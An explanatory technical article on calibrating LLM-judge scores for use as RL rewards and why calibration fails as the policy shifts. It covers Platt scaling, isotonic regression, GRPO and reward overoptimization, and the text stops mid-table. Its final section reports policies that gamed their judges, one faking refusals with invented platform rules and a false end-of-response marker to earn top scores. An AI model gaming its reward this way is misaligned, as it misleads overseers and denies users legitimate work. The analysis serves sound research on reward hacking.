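# Why calibration of LLM judge scores breaks when reinforcement learning changes the policy

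## How judge scores are calibrated and used as rewards

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs. Developers use judges for outputs that a simple program can't mark right or wrong, such as summaries, essays, advice and proofs. The scores can be used for evaluation or as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model samples outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The policy is the model being trained, or the distribution of outputs it produces, and the base policy is the policy before this training starts. The true reward is the quantity the judge should estimate, such as a human rating or whether an answer is correct.

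Raw judge scores often have systematic errors. For example, a judge may be too generous or use only the top half of its scale. The usual remedy is to collect some outputs with human ratings or checked answers and fit a calibration map, a function that turns raw scores into numbers that agree with these labels on average. But the labelled outputs come from only one or a few policies, and reinforcement learning then changes the policy. Whether the map stays accurate after training depends on how the score, the map and the training work.

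### From a judge prompt to a number

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) sets out the scoring scheme that many later judges copy. The prompt describes the task (rate a summary of a news article on one metric), defines the criterion (coherence, from 1 to 5), and lists evaluation steps that the judge model wrote beforehand. It then gives the article, the summary and a form with a blank next to "Coherence", and the next token the model produces is the score.

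Taking that token at face value throws information away. Liu and colleagues noticed that a single digit often dominated the answers, and that models returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so a great many outputs tied. They used the probabilities of all the score tokens instead:

$$s = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

In the paper's example, a summary of a newspaper story about a football pundit gets a weighted score of 2.59. Probabilities of 0.06, 0.42, 0.40, 0.11 and 0.01 on the tokens 1 to 5 would give that score (these numbers are made up to show the arithmetic). The most likely token is 2, and it would also be 2 for a much worse summary with nearly all its probability on that token, but the worse summary's weighted score would be close to 2.

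Probability weighting needs no labels or fitted parameters, but it assumes that the spread of the token probabilities carries information about quality. The evidence for this is decent. On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries with human ratings, weighting raised the average rank correlation with the humans from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues had to estimate GPT-4's probabilities from 20 samples because OpenAI's interface hid them. In a broader comparison across four judges, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the weighted mean picked the better response more often than the most likely token in 92 of 120 cases. It also found that written reasoning before the score narrows the distribution. With GPT-4o scoring single responses on one benchmark, the average standard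 deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves less information for the weighted mean to use.

A judge's score can also be used directly as a reward. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted an off-the-shelf model to rate outputs from 1 to 10, computed the same weighted sum, and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1, so that a 6.4 becomes 0.2. They then trained a summarization policy on that number. Human raters preferred its summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, so an uncorrected score can improve a policy. They used an off-the-shelf judge partly because a reward model trained on samples from the initial policy goes "stale" as the policy changes, while the judge has no such training set. Fitting a calibration map on the initial policy's outputs reintroduces this problem, because the map depends on samples that the policy moves away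 from.

### Calibration is relative to a distribution

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an output, $R$ the true reward and $s$ the score. The score has calibration on a distribution $D$ of prompts and outputs if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,R(x,y) \mid s(x,y)=c\,\big] = c \quad \text{for every score } c.$$

If a judge is calibrated, the outputs it scores 0.8 have an average true reward of 0.8. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same condition for judges that compare two responses, where the score is the share of people who would prefer the second one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a population. It does not guarantee that the score for any particular output is accurate.

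A judge is calibrated only with respect to a distribution $D$, which people tend to omit when they talk about "a calibrated judge". Suppose the outputs with a score of 0.8 are a mixture of careful solutions, which are right 90% of the time, and fluent bluffs, which are right 40% of the time. If there are four careful solutions for every bluff, the average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so the score is calibrated. If the policy then changes until the two kinds are equally common, the average accuracy at that score falls to 0.65, even though the judge and the map are unchanged and each text still gets the same score.

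Raw scores can be poorly calibrated even before reinforcement learning begins. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) took a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs and passed its output through the logistic function, the standard way to map a number to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting scores averaged 0.90 on answers of which 47% were correct. This gap is unsurprising, because preference training fixes only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt and leaves the overall level free. Someone therefore has to fit a correction before the scores can be read as probabilities.

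### Ways of correcting the score

**Mean and spread.** The simplest map shifts the scores and stretches them. Say that on some labelled summaries the judge's scores average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the human ratings average 2.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The map is

$$g(s) = \mu_H + \frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_J}\,(s-\mu_J),$$

with $H$ for human and $J$ for judge. The 2.59 from above lies 1.22 standard deviations below the judge's average, so it becomes 2.8 − 1.22 = 1.58. The fit needs just four numbers. It doesn't even need to know which human rating belongs to which summary, provided both sets come from the same population. In exchange it assumes that judge and humans order the outputs alike and differ only in where their scales sit and how widely they use them.

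If the analyst has matched pairs of judge and human scores and fits a straight line by least squares, the slope is also multiplied by the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge score of 2.59 becomes 2.19 instead of 1.58. If the relation is linear, 2.19 is the average human rating of summaries with that judge score, so it is the calibrated value. The 1.58 is too extreme, because using it would mean assuming that humans would have fully agreed with a noisy judge's low score.

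Some normalizations use no labels, only the distribution of the judge's scores, which doesn't show how the true answers are distributed. Batch calibration, for example, divides each of the judge's probabilities by the judge's average for that option over the current batch, which removes a general lean towards one option. Li and colleagues tried it on two judges that compare pairs of responses, with votes from Gemini-2.5-Flash under varied personas standing in for human annotators. Calibration error barely changed for one judge (0.129 to 0.126) and rose slightly for the other.

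**Platt scaling.** Where the true reward is right or wrong, the standard map works on log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$g(p) = \sigma\big(a\cdot \operatorname{logit}(p) + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. The slope $a$ makes the scores more or less extreme and the shift $b$ moves them all up or down. Take $a = 0.72$ and $b = -1$. A raw score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, which the map turns into 0.58, a probability of 0.64. A raw 0.60 drops to 0.33.

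The fit uses judge scores paired with right-or-wrong labels, and it chooses the two parameters that make the labels most likely. With only two parameters to fit, about a hundred labels can be enough. The method assumes that the same slope and shift correct the judge's error across the whole range of scores and for every kind of output. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their parameters on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, written by four models other than the one they went on to train, and then froze them. For their own judge, whose score comes from a specially trained output layer, the slope was 1.04, so the correction is almost a pure shift. For a judge on the same underlying model whose score comes from ordinary token probabilities, the slope was 0.72, which indicates overconfidence.

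Temperature scaling fits a slope but no shift. In tests by Li and colleagues, it lowered the calibration error of a Gemma-2-9B judge from 0.129 to 0.083 without changing the judge's verdicts, so agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%.

**Isotonic regression.** This method requires only that a higher raw score never maps to a lower calibrated one, without assuming a fixed shape for the curve. Of the functions that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled pairs. Suppose a judge gives each score from 1 to 5 equally often, and the success rates at those scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. The rates at 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.35. It does the same at 4 and 5, where the average is 0.65. The result is a step function with values 0.1, 0.35 and 0.65.

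Isotonic regression can fit almost any distortion, but it estimates each step only from the labels in that step, so it needs more data than Platt scaling. Beyond the highest labelled score, the usual implementations keep the value of the last step. Pooling also creates ties. If it merges scores 4 and 5, outputs with either score get the same calibrated value, and a policy trained on that value gets no extra reward for producing a 5 instead of a 4.

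**Quantile matching.** Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, borrow a technique from educational testing, where examiners use it to put two versions of an exam on one scale. Let $F_J(s)$ be the share of the judge's scores at or below $s$, and $F_H$ the same for human ratings. The map is

$$g(s) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(s)\big),$$

so the judge's tenth percentile becomes the humans' tenth percentile, and so on up the scale. Imagine a judge that gives 10% of outputs a 2, 20% a 3, 50% a 4 and 20% a 5, while humans give 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% to the ratings 1 to 5. The judge's 2 becomes a 1, its 3 becomes a 2, and its 4 and 5 stay where they are. Subasic and colleagues fit this on a small labelled "anchor set" and can update it one label at a time.

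In a comparison of 17 correction methods on five datasets of human ratings, all on five-point scales, quantile matching ranked first overall. Its median error was 31% below that of the raw judge, and it moved the distribution of scores 28% closer to the human one. Isotonic regression cut the error by 26%, but its score distribution ended up about 9% further from the human one than the raw scores had been. This is because isotonic regression estimates the average human rating at each judge score, and when the judge is noisy, those averages bunch closer to the middle than the human ratings themselves.

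Quantile matching gives judge scores a realistic spread, which is reasonable to want in evaluation reports. But it is flawed as a form of calibration in the sense defined above, because the formula uses only the separate distributions of judge and human scores. Even if a judge's scores were pure noise, the matched scores would reproduce the human distribution perfectly, and the extreme scores would be meaningless. In these experiments, the median rank correlation with the humans was 0.494. At around that level, if both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, when the matched scale puts an output one standard deviation above average, humans will on average score it only about half a standard deviation above. This is the same problem as in the earlier comparison of 1.58 and 2.19, but with curves instead of straight lines.

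Calibration did not change that median of 0.494. This is almost guaranteed for the maps described here, because a non-decreasing function can't reverse the order of two outputs; at worst, it ties them. Subasic and colleagues found that the median was also unchanged for their non-monotone methods. So if a judge ranks a polished wrong answer above a clumsy right one, none of these corrections will fix the ranking.

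### Measuring calibration and measuring ranking

Nearly every experiment on this subject uses three statistics, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.9, and 42 of those are correct, a rate of 0.70. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.3, and 10 of those are correct, a rate of 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the outputs into bins by score and averages the gap between score and success rate, with each bin weighted by its size:

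$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the success rate in bin $B_m$, $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average score in that bin, and $N$ is the number of outputs. The example gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the value depends on how the analyst draws the bins, so small differences in it between papers don't mean much.

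The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and only reporting the true probabilities minimizes it in expectation. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
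|---|---|---|---|
| Raw (0.9 and 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.226 | 0.72 |
| Calibrated (0.70 and 0.25) | 0 | 0.201 | 0.72 |
| Constant (0.52 for every answer) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The judge in the bottom row gives every answer a score of 0.52. Because 52 in 100 answers in the example are correct, it is perfectly calibrated on this distribution, but it is useless as a reward because it can't train the policy to favor any output over another. The raw score would train a better model, even though it is badly calibrated. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to decide any of their offline comparisons, relying instead on the Brier score and a similar measure, log-loss.

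### From the score to a change in the policy

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward by following its gradient. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives output $y$ to prompt $x$. For one prompt, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The factor $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes output $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is a signed weight, usually the reward minus the average reward for the same prompt, so the update makes above-average outputs more likely and below-average outputs less likely. The outputs come from the current $\pi$, so their distribution changes slightly after each update.

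GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates the average by brute force. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt (64 in the original experiments), scores them all, and sets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that dividing by the standard deviation biases training, and proposed a variant without the division called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"). Suppose a judge gives four outputs scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. The top and bottom outputs have advantages of 0.01 and −0.01 without the division, and about 1.41 and −1.41 with it. In a group where two outputs score 0.9 and two score 0.1, the division gives advantages of only ±1. Differences that may be only judge noise can therefore get a larger update than the gap between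 0.9 and 0.1. Together with subtracting the mean, the division also cancels any uniform shift and stretch applied by a calibration map.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the effect has an exact form. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and in large groups an improvement on that prompt has a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 7 for one it solves 2% of the time. Without dividing by the standard deviation, every prompt has a weight of 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes this as a difference in objectives. Standard GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$.

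Both versions subtract the group mean, so training depends on how scores differ between outputs to the same prompt. The metrics from the last section, when pooled over many prompts, can look good even if there are no such differences. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% of outputs correct, and half are hard, with 20% correct, and a judge gives every output to an easy prompt 0.9 and every output to a hard prompt 0.2. Its ECE is zero, its Brier score is 0.125 and its AUROC is 0.85. But all the scores within each group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

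Most training on learned rewards adds a restraint. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy and the KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it. A large $\beta$ means a weak restraint. (Many papers write $\beta$ for the penalty weight itself, the inverse of the $\beta$ here.) The idea, as Liu and colleagues put it in the Dr. GRPO paper, is to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. They drop the penalty in their own runs because a rule-based answer checker is accurate everywhere, an excuse that a judge doesn't have. Gao and colleagues (2022) made the classic measurements of what goes wrong, reward overoptimization: as the policy moves away from its starting point the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks and then falls.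 Explicit KL penalties bought more learned reward at the same KL distance but no additional true reward, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recounts.

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and it explains a good deal about why calibration is fragile. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)},$$

the base policy with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward, a so-called exponential tilt. $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it. Solve the formula for $r$, substitute that into the objective, and the objective becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big)$.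 The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but it shows the direction in which they move the policy and how strongly the reward can change it. Suppose the base policy produces three kinds of output for some prompt, where 60% of outputs score 0.2, 39% score 0.5, and 1% score 0.9. With $\beta = 10$, the tilt multiplies these shares by $e^2$, $e^5$ and $e^9$, or about 7, 148 and 8,100. After normalization, the new shares are 3%, 40% and 57%. The type that made up 1% of outputs is now the majority because of its high score, whether or not it deserved that score. A calibration map fitted to 1,000 labelled outputs of the base policy would have been based on only about ten outputs of that type.

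## When a calibrated score should survive training, and three ways it fails

A calibration map can stay correct after reinforcement learning, even when the policy changes a lot, if the reward is the calibrated score. This is because the exponential tilt reweights outputs by their reward alone.

### The favourable case

Write $g(x,y)$ for the calibrated score of output $y$ to prompt $x$. The argument needs four assumptions:

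1. Calibration is exact for each prompt: among the base policy's outputs to $x$ with score $c$, the average true reward is $c$.
2. Training yields the exact tilt on the calibrated score, $\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta g(x,y)}$.
3. The judge and the map stay fixed, so an output keeps its score throughout training.
4. The true reward depends only on the prompt and the output, whichever policy wrote it.

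Take two outputs $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, both with score $c$. The tilt multiplies both probabilities by $e^{\beta c}$ and divides both by the same constant, so

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\beta(y'\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)}.$$

Outputs with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. The average true reward at score $c$ depends only on those outputs' true rewards and relative frequencies, so it's still $c$, and the score is calibrated under the new policy. In the earlier example, a score of 0.8 was calibrated because there were four careful solutions for every bluff. The tilt changes the frequency of both by the same factor, so the ratio stays at four to one.

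The average true reward can't fall either. Because calibration still holds, it equals the average score, and differentiating the average score with respect to $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[R\mid x] = \frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g\mid x] = \operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(g\mid x) \ge 0.$$

If 60% of the outputs to a prompt score 0.2 and 40% score 0.8, the base policy succeeds 44% of the time. A tilt with $\beta=2$ changes the shares to 31% and 69%, and the success rate rises to 61%. A larger $\beta$ would raise it further, toward a limit of 80%.

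Real training doesn't reach the exact tilt. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call the exact tilt a simplifying assumption, and Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that sampling even one token from it exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation. But calibration survives any reweighting, exponential or not, that depends only on the prompt and the score, and the average true reward can't fall if the weight never decreases as the score rises. Idealized GRPO meets both conditions. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) shows that with infinitely large groups and no clipping of the updates, GRPO reweights the reference policy by an exponential of the standardized reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives a different formula, which divides the reference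 probability by a term that shrinks as the output's advantage grows. Under either formula, two outputs with equal scores for the same prompt get equal weights.

This result doesn't guarantee that the score is safe to optimize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, and concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards to be safe in this sense, which a calibrated score usually doesn't. A policy that writes only the bluffs scored 0.8 succeeds 40% of the time, but its average score is higher than that of a policy whose outputs score 0.7 and succeed 70% of the time. The derivation shows only that the tilt never leads from the base policy to the all-bluff policy.

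Calibration also depends on averaging the true reward among outputs with the same score. It is not enough for the score's errors to average zero among outputs of the same true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) constructs an example in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, and has a normal error with a variance of 4 for the rest. Nearly all extremely high scores then belong to middling outputs with large positive errors. Selecting harder for high scores raises the score without limit, while the average true quality levels off.

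### Too few labels where training leads

Developers can only estimate the calibration map from labels, and the tilt toward high scores then favors outputs that the estimate overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Exact calibration for each prompt would prevent this, because outputs with a score of 0.9 would be worth 0.9 on average however the policy came to produce them.

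The damage is greatest at high scores, which are often rare under the base policy. Recall the base policy with 60% of outputs at 0.2, 39% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.9. Suppose that the map is right at 0.2 and 0.5, but only 30% of the outputs at 0.9 are correct. The expected calibration error on the base policy is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, which looks excellent. A sample of 100 labelled outputs has a 37% chance of containing none with a score of 0.9, and in that case the value of the map there is pure extrapolation. The tilt then has these effects:

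| $\beta$ | Share of outputs scored 0.9 | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 1% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 18% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.89 | 0.30 |

At first the true reward rises, because outputs scored 0.5 replace outputs scored 0.2. Then the overrated outputs come to dominate, and the true reward falls below its starting point while the average score keeps climbing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes a similar example exactly, with a proxy that overrates two rare, low-quality outputs. The true reward starts at 0.31, peaks at about 0.67 and drops to about 0.40 under stronger optimization. With sampling many outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, the true reward peaks at about 0.68 and eventually approaches 0.10.

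Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out how much errors at the top matter. They assume that the true rewards of base-policy outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy's scores have the same distribution but may put outputs in the wrong order. After the tilt, the share of outputs that comes from the top fraction $c$ of scores is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\beta c}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

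With $\beta=10$, the top tenth of scores supplies 63% of the trained policy's outputs. The KL divergence from the base policy is the same whether the proxy orders the outputs well or badly, so it can't be used to detect a bad ordering. Zhang and colleagues computed the trade-off for several patterns of error. If the proxy reverses the order of the best outputs, the policy looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but gets much worse as the divergence grows. If the proxy orders the top 10% correctly and misgrades everything else, the policy comes close to the best achievable result at a moderate KL divergence. A label at the top of the scale is therefore far more useful than one in the middle, but sampling from the base policy mostly yields labels for the middle.

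Adding more base-policy labels improves the calibration map only slowly, because so few of them fall at the top, and may never correct it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if no setting of a reward model's parameters matches human preferences exactly, a model fitted on the initial policy's outputs is generally no longer the best fit once the policy has moved, even with unlimited data. The same applies to a calibration map with two parameters. With unlimited base-policy labels, Platt scaling in the example would still turn a raw 0.9 into about 0.84, because 99% of the labels lie outside the top range and largely determine the fitted curve.

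Isotonic regression with unlimited labels would do better. Because outputs scored 0.9 succeed less often than those scored 0.5, it would pool both at about 0.495. This pooled score is calibrated, so the favourable case applies again and training no longer favours the overrated outputs. This requires enough labels to detect the reversal. Otherwise, both methods can miss rare overrated outputs, which is why Dandapanthula and colleagues change where the labels come from.

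### One map for many different prompts

The derivation assumed calibration for each prompt separately, but developers nearly always fit one calibration map to labels from many prompts. A score of 0.7 may then be correct only on average, because outputs with that score usually succeed on easy prompts and often fail on hard ones.

Suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On each kind, 20% of the base policy's outputs score 0.7. These outputs succeed 90% of the time on easy prompts and 50% of the time on hard ones, so their pooled success rate is 0.7, which matches their score. The remaining outputs score 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones, and they succeed at those rates. The map is therefore perfectly calibrated over the whole set of prompts.

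Under the exact tilt with $\beta=5$, the share of outputs scoring 0.7 falls from 20% to 8% on easy prompts, where 0.7 is a poor score, and rises from 20% to 83% on hard prompts, where it's the best score available. About nine in ten outputs scoring 0.7 now come from hard prompts, and the success rate across all outputs with that score is 0.54. The score is no longer calibrated, even though the labels were unlimited, the tilt was exact and the prompts stayed the same.

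In this example, the policy's success rate still rises from 0.54 to 0.67, because the score never ranks a worse output above a better one for the same prompt. But the average score rises from 0.54 to 0.74, so using it to track progress would overstate the gain by more than half.

Developers can also change the mix themselves by training on harder prompts than those in the calibration set. The simplest model of this is label shift: the share of correct outputs changes, while the scores of correct outputs, and those of wrong outputs, are distributed as before. Bayes' rule then gives the new meaning of a score. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) states the rule for any number of classes, and with only right and wrong outputs it is easiest to read in odds. If the success rate goes from $q_0$ to $q_1$, a calibrated score $p$ comes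 to mean $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q_1/(1-q_1)}{q_0/(1-q_0)}.$$

Agnihotri and Kapoor's mathematics experiments provide realistic rates. Of the answers they used to fit their map, 36% were correct. In a later run on hard problems, 17% of the policy's answers were correct, while the average reward was 0.28. The odds of success fall from 0.5625 to 0.205 between the two sets, so every score's odds shrink by a factor of 0.364. For a score of 0.70, the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.85, which is a probability of 0.46. By the same calculation, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 0.77, and a score of 0.30 to 0.13.

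This error is easy to correct. Multiplying the odds by 0.364 is the same as adding −1.01 to the log-odds, so Platt scaling needs only a new shift parameter, and the slope can stay the same. A small labelled sample from the new prompts is enough to estimate the shift. If label shift holds, unlabelled outputs are enough, because the method in the 2019 paper estimates the new success rate by maximum likelihood from the calibrated scores alone. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it has no shift parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that adding a bias term for each class improved adaptation for this reason.

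Label shift describes a change of prompts better than it describes reinforcement learning, so applying its formula after training can make accurate scores wrong. In the favourable case above, training raised the success rate from 44% to 61% and left every score accurate. Adjusting for the higher success rate with the formula would change a correct 0.80 to 0.89. The formula assumes that the distribution of scores among wrong outputs stays the same, but the tilt makes high scores more common among them too.

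### Training changes features that the score doesn't capture

Real training also breaks the assumption that outputs with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. A policy uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so an update that makes one output more likely also makes similar outputs more likely, on this prompt and on others. If a style of answer tends to get high scores, it can spread to answers where it adds nothing.

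*Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models from scratch on mixtures of mathematics datasets with different answer formats, then applied reinforcement learning. Within the first epoch, the models converged on one dataset's format and suppressed the others. If training had only reweighted the original policy's answers by a right-or-wrong reward, correct answers in every format would have kept their old relative frequencies. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats.

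The effect on calibration can be large. Suppose 100 base-policy outputs score 0.9 and 90 of them are right, so the score is calibrated. Two of the wrong outputs share a persuasive format, such as ending with a confident claim that every step was checked. If training makes that format 50 times as common and doesn't change how often the other outputs appear, those two become 100. Now 90 of 198 outputs are right, so outputs that score 0.9 have a success rate of about 0.45.

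A general formula covers this case. Let $w=\pi/\pi_0$ be the factor by which training has changed an output's probability. If the score was calibrated on the base policy, the error at score $c$ under the new policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R\mid g=c]-c \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,R\mid g=c)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\mid g=c]}.$$

In the example, the average of $w$ is 1.98 and its covariance with correctness is −0.88, which gives an error of −0.45. So calibration breaks at a score if training favors the better or the worse outputs among those with that score. The size of the overall change in the policy doesn't matter by itself. The formula also covers the case of easy and hard prompts, where $w$ was much larger for outputs to hard prompts.

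Refitting the map on the new policy's outputs would turn 0.9 into 0.45. That restores calibration, so the average score would no longer mislead developers. But the 90 right outputs and the 100 persuasive wrong ones would still get the same reward, so the reward still wouldn't favor the right ones. No function of the score alone can separate them, however many labels are used to fit it. Under label shift, a new shift parameter repairs the error, but here either the judge has to improve or the correction has to use something besides the score, such as whether the format is present.

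Multicalibration research covers corrections of the latter kind. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), the guarantee carries over to a new distribution if the functions that define the groups can closely approximate the ratio of new to old probabilities, the $w$ above. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) uses a similar condition. For the exact tilt, $w$ depends only on the prompt and the score, so calibration for each prompt is sufficient. For the persuasive format, the developer would have to include it among the groups before training makes it common, which is hard to do if nobody has seen the format yet.

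Features can also spread under an exact tilt if the score rewards them directly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyzes a reward with a spurious component and finds that the tilt gains an extra factor, which depends on how that component varies among outputs of equal true acceptability. If polish and correctness are correlated in the labeled data but not in the trained policy's outputs, training can favor polished outputs that aren't correct. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the same kind of breakdown, where the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy and optimization destroys the correlation.

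### Policies trained against reasoning and non-reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a format that hardly anyone would have thought to label came to dominate a policy's outputs. The reference judge, whose scores stand in for the true reward, was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model. It scored outputs from 0 to 9, and these scores were the labels for training smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

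The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference score. Fine-tuning on about 164,000 examples fitted the judges' scores to the reference scores on a particular set of outputs, written by a pool of other language models. This served a similar purpose to a calibration map, although no separate map was used.

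Liu and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies against these judges. The reward was a probability-weighted score, as in G-EVAL. Training used GRPO with eight outputs per prompt and ran for up to 1,200 steps, by default without a KL penalty. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the policy's outputs on 1,000 held-out prompts.

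Most policies trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually got the maximum score of 9 from that judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but even the judge with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 tested with that judge and the Llama policy. Even a small change from the base policy can shift it toward outputs that the judge overrates.

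With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the reference scores also kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Training looked successful by the study's own measure, but the researchers found problems when they read the outputs.

The Llama policy refused to write a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, saying that platform rules forbade writing text. It then printed a fake end-of-response marker, praised the refusal as correct, and made up rules that banned this exact request, including 350-word essays. The reference judge accepted the invented rules, reasoned that refusing was right, and gave the response a 9. The researchers inspected 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to treat outputs crafted to get a high score as very poor, and adding warnings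 about this exact pattern didn't help.

A 9 presumably marked a good answer on the outputs that the judges learned from, but after the policy was trained, it marked a fake refusal. This combines two of the failures above. Such refusals must have been very rare in the labelled data, so the labels hardly constrained their scores. Once they became common, they received the same 9 as an excellent essay, and rescaling the scores could not have separated the two.

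The usual check on a judge, its agreement with reference scores on a fixed test set, did not predict any of this. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, shown here on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Falls |
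| Non-reasoning, 14B, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Falls |
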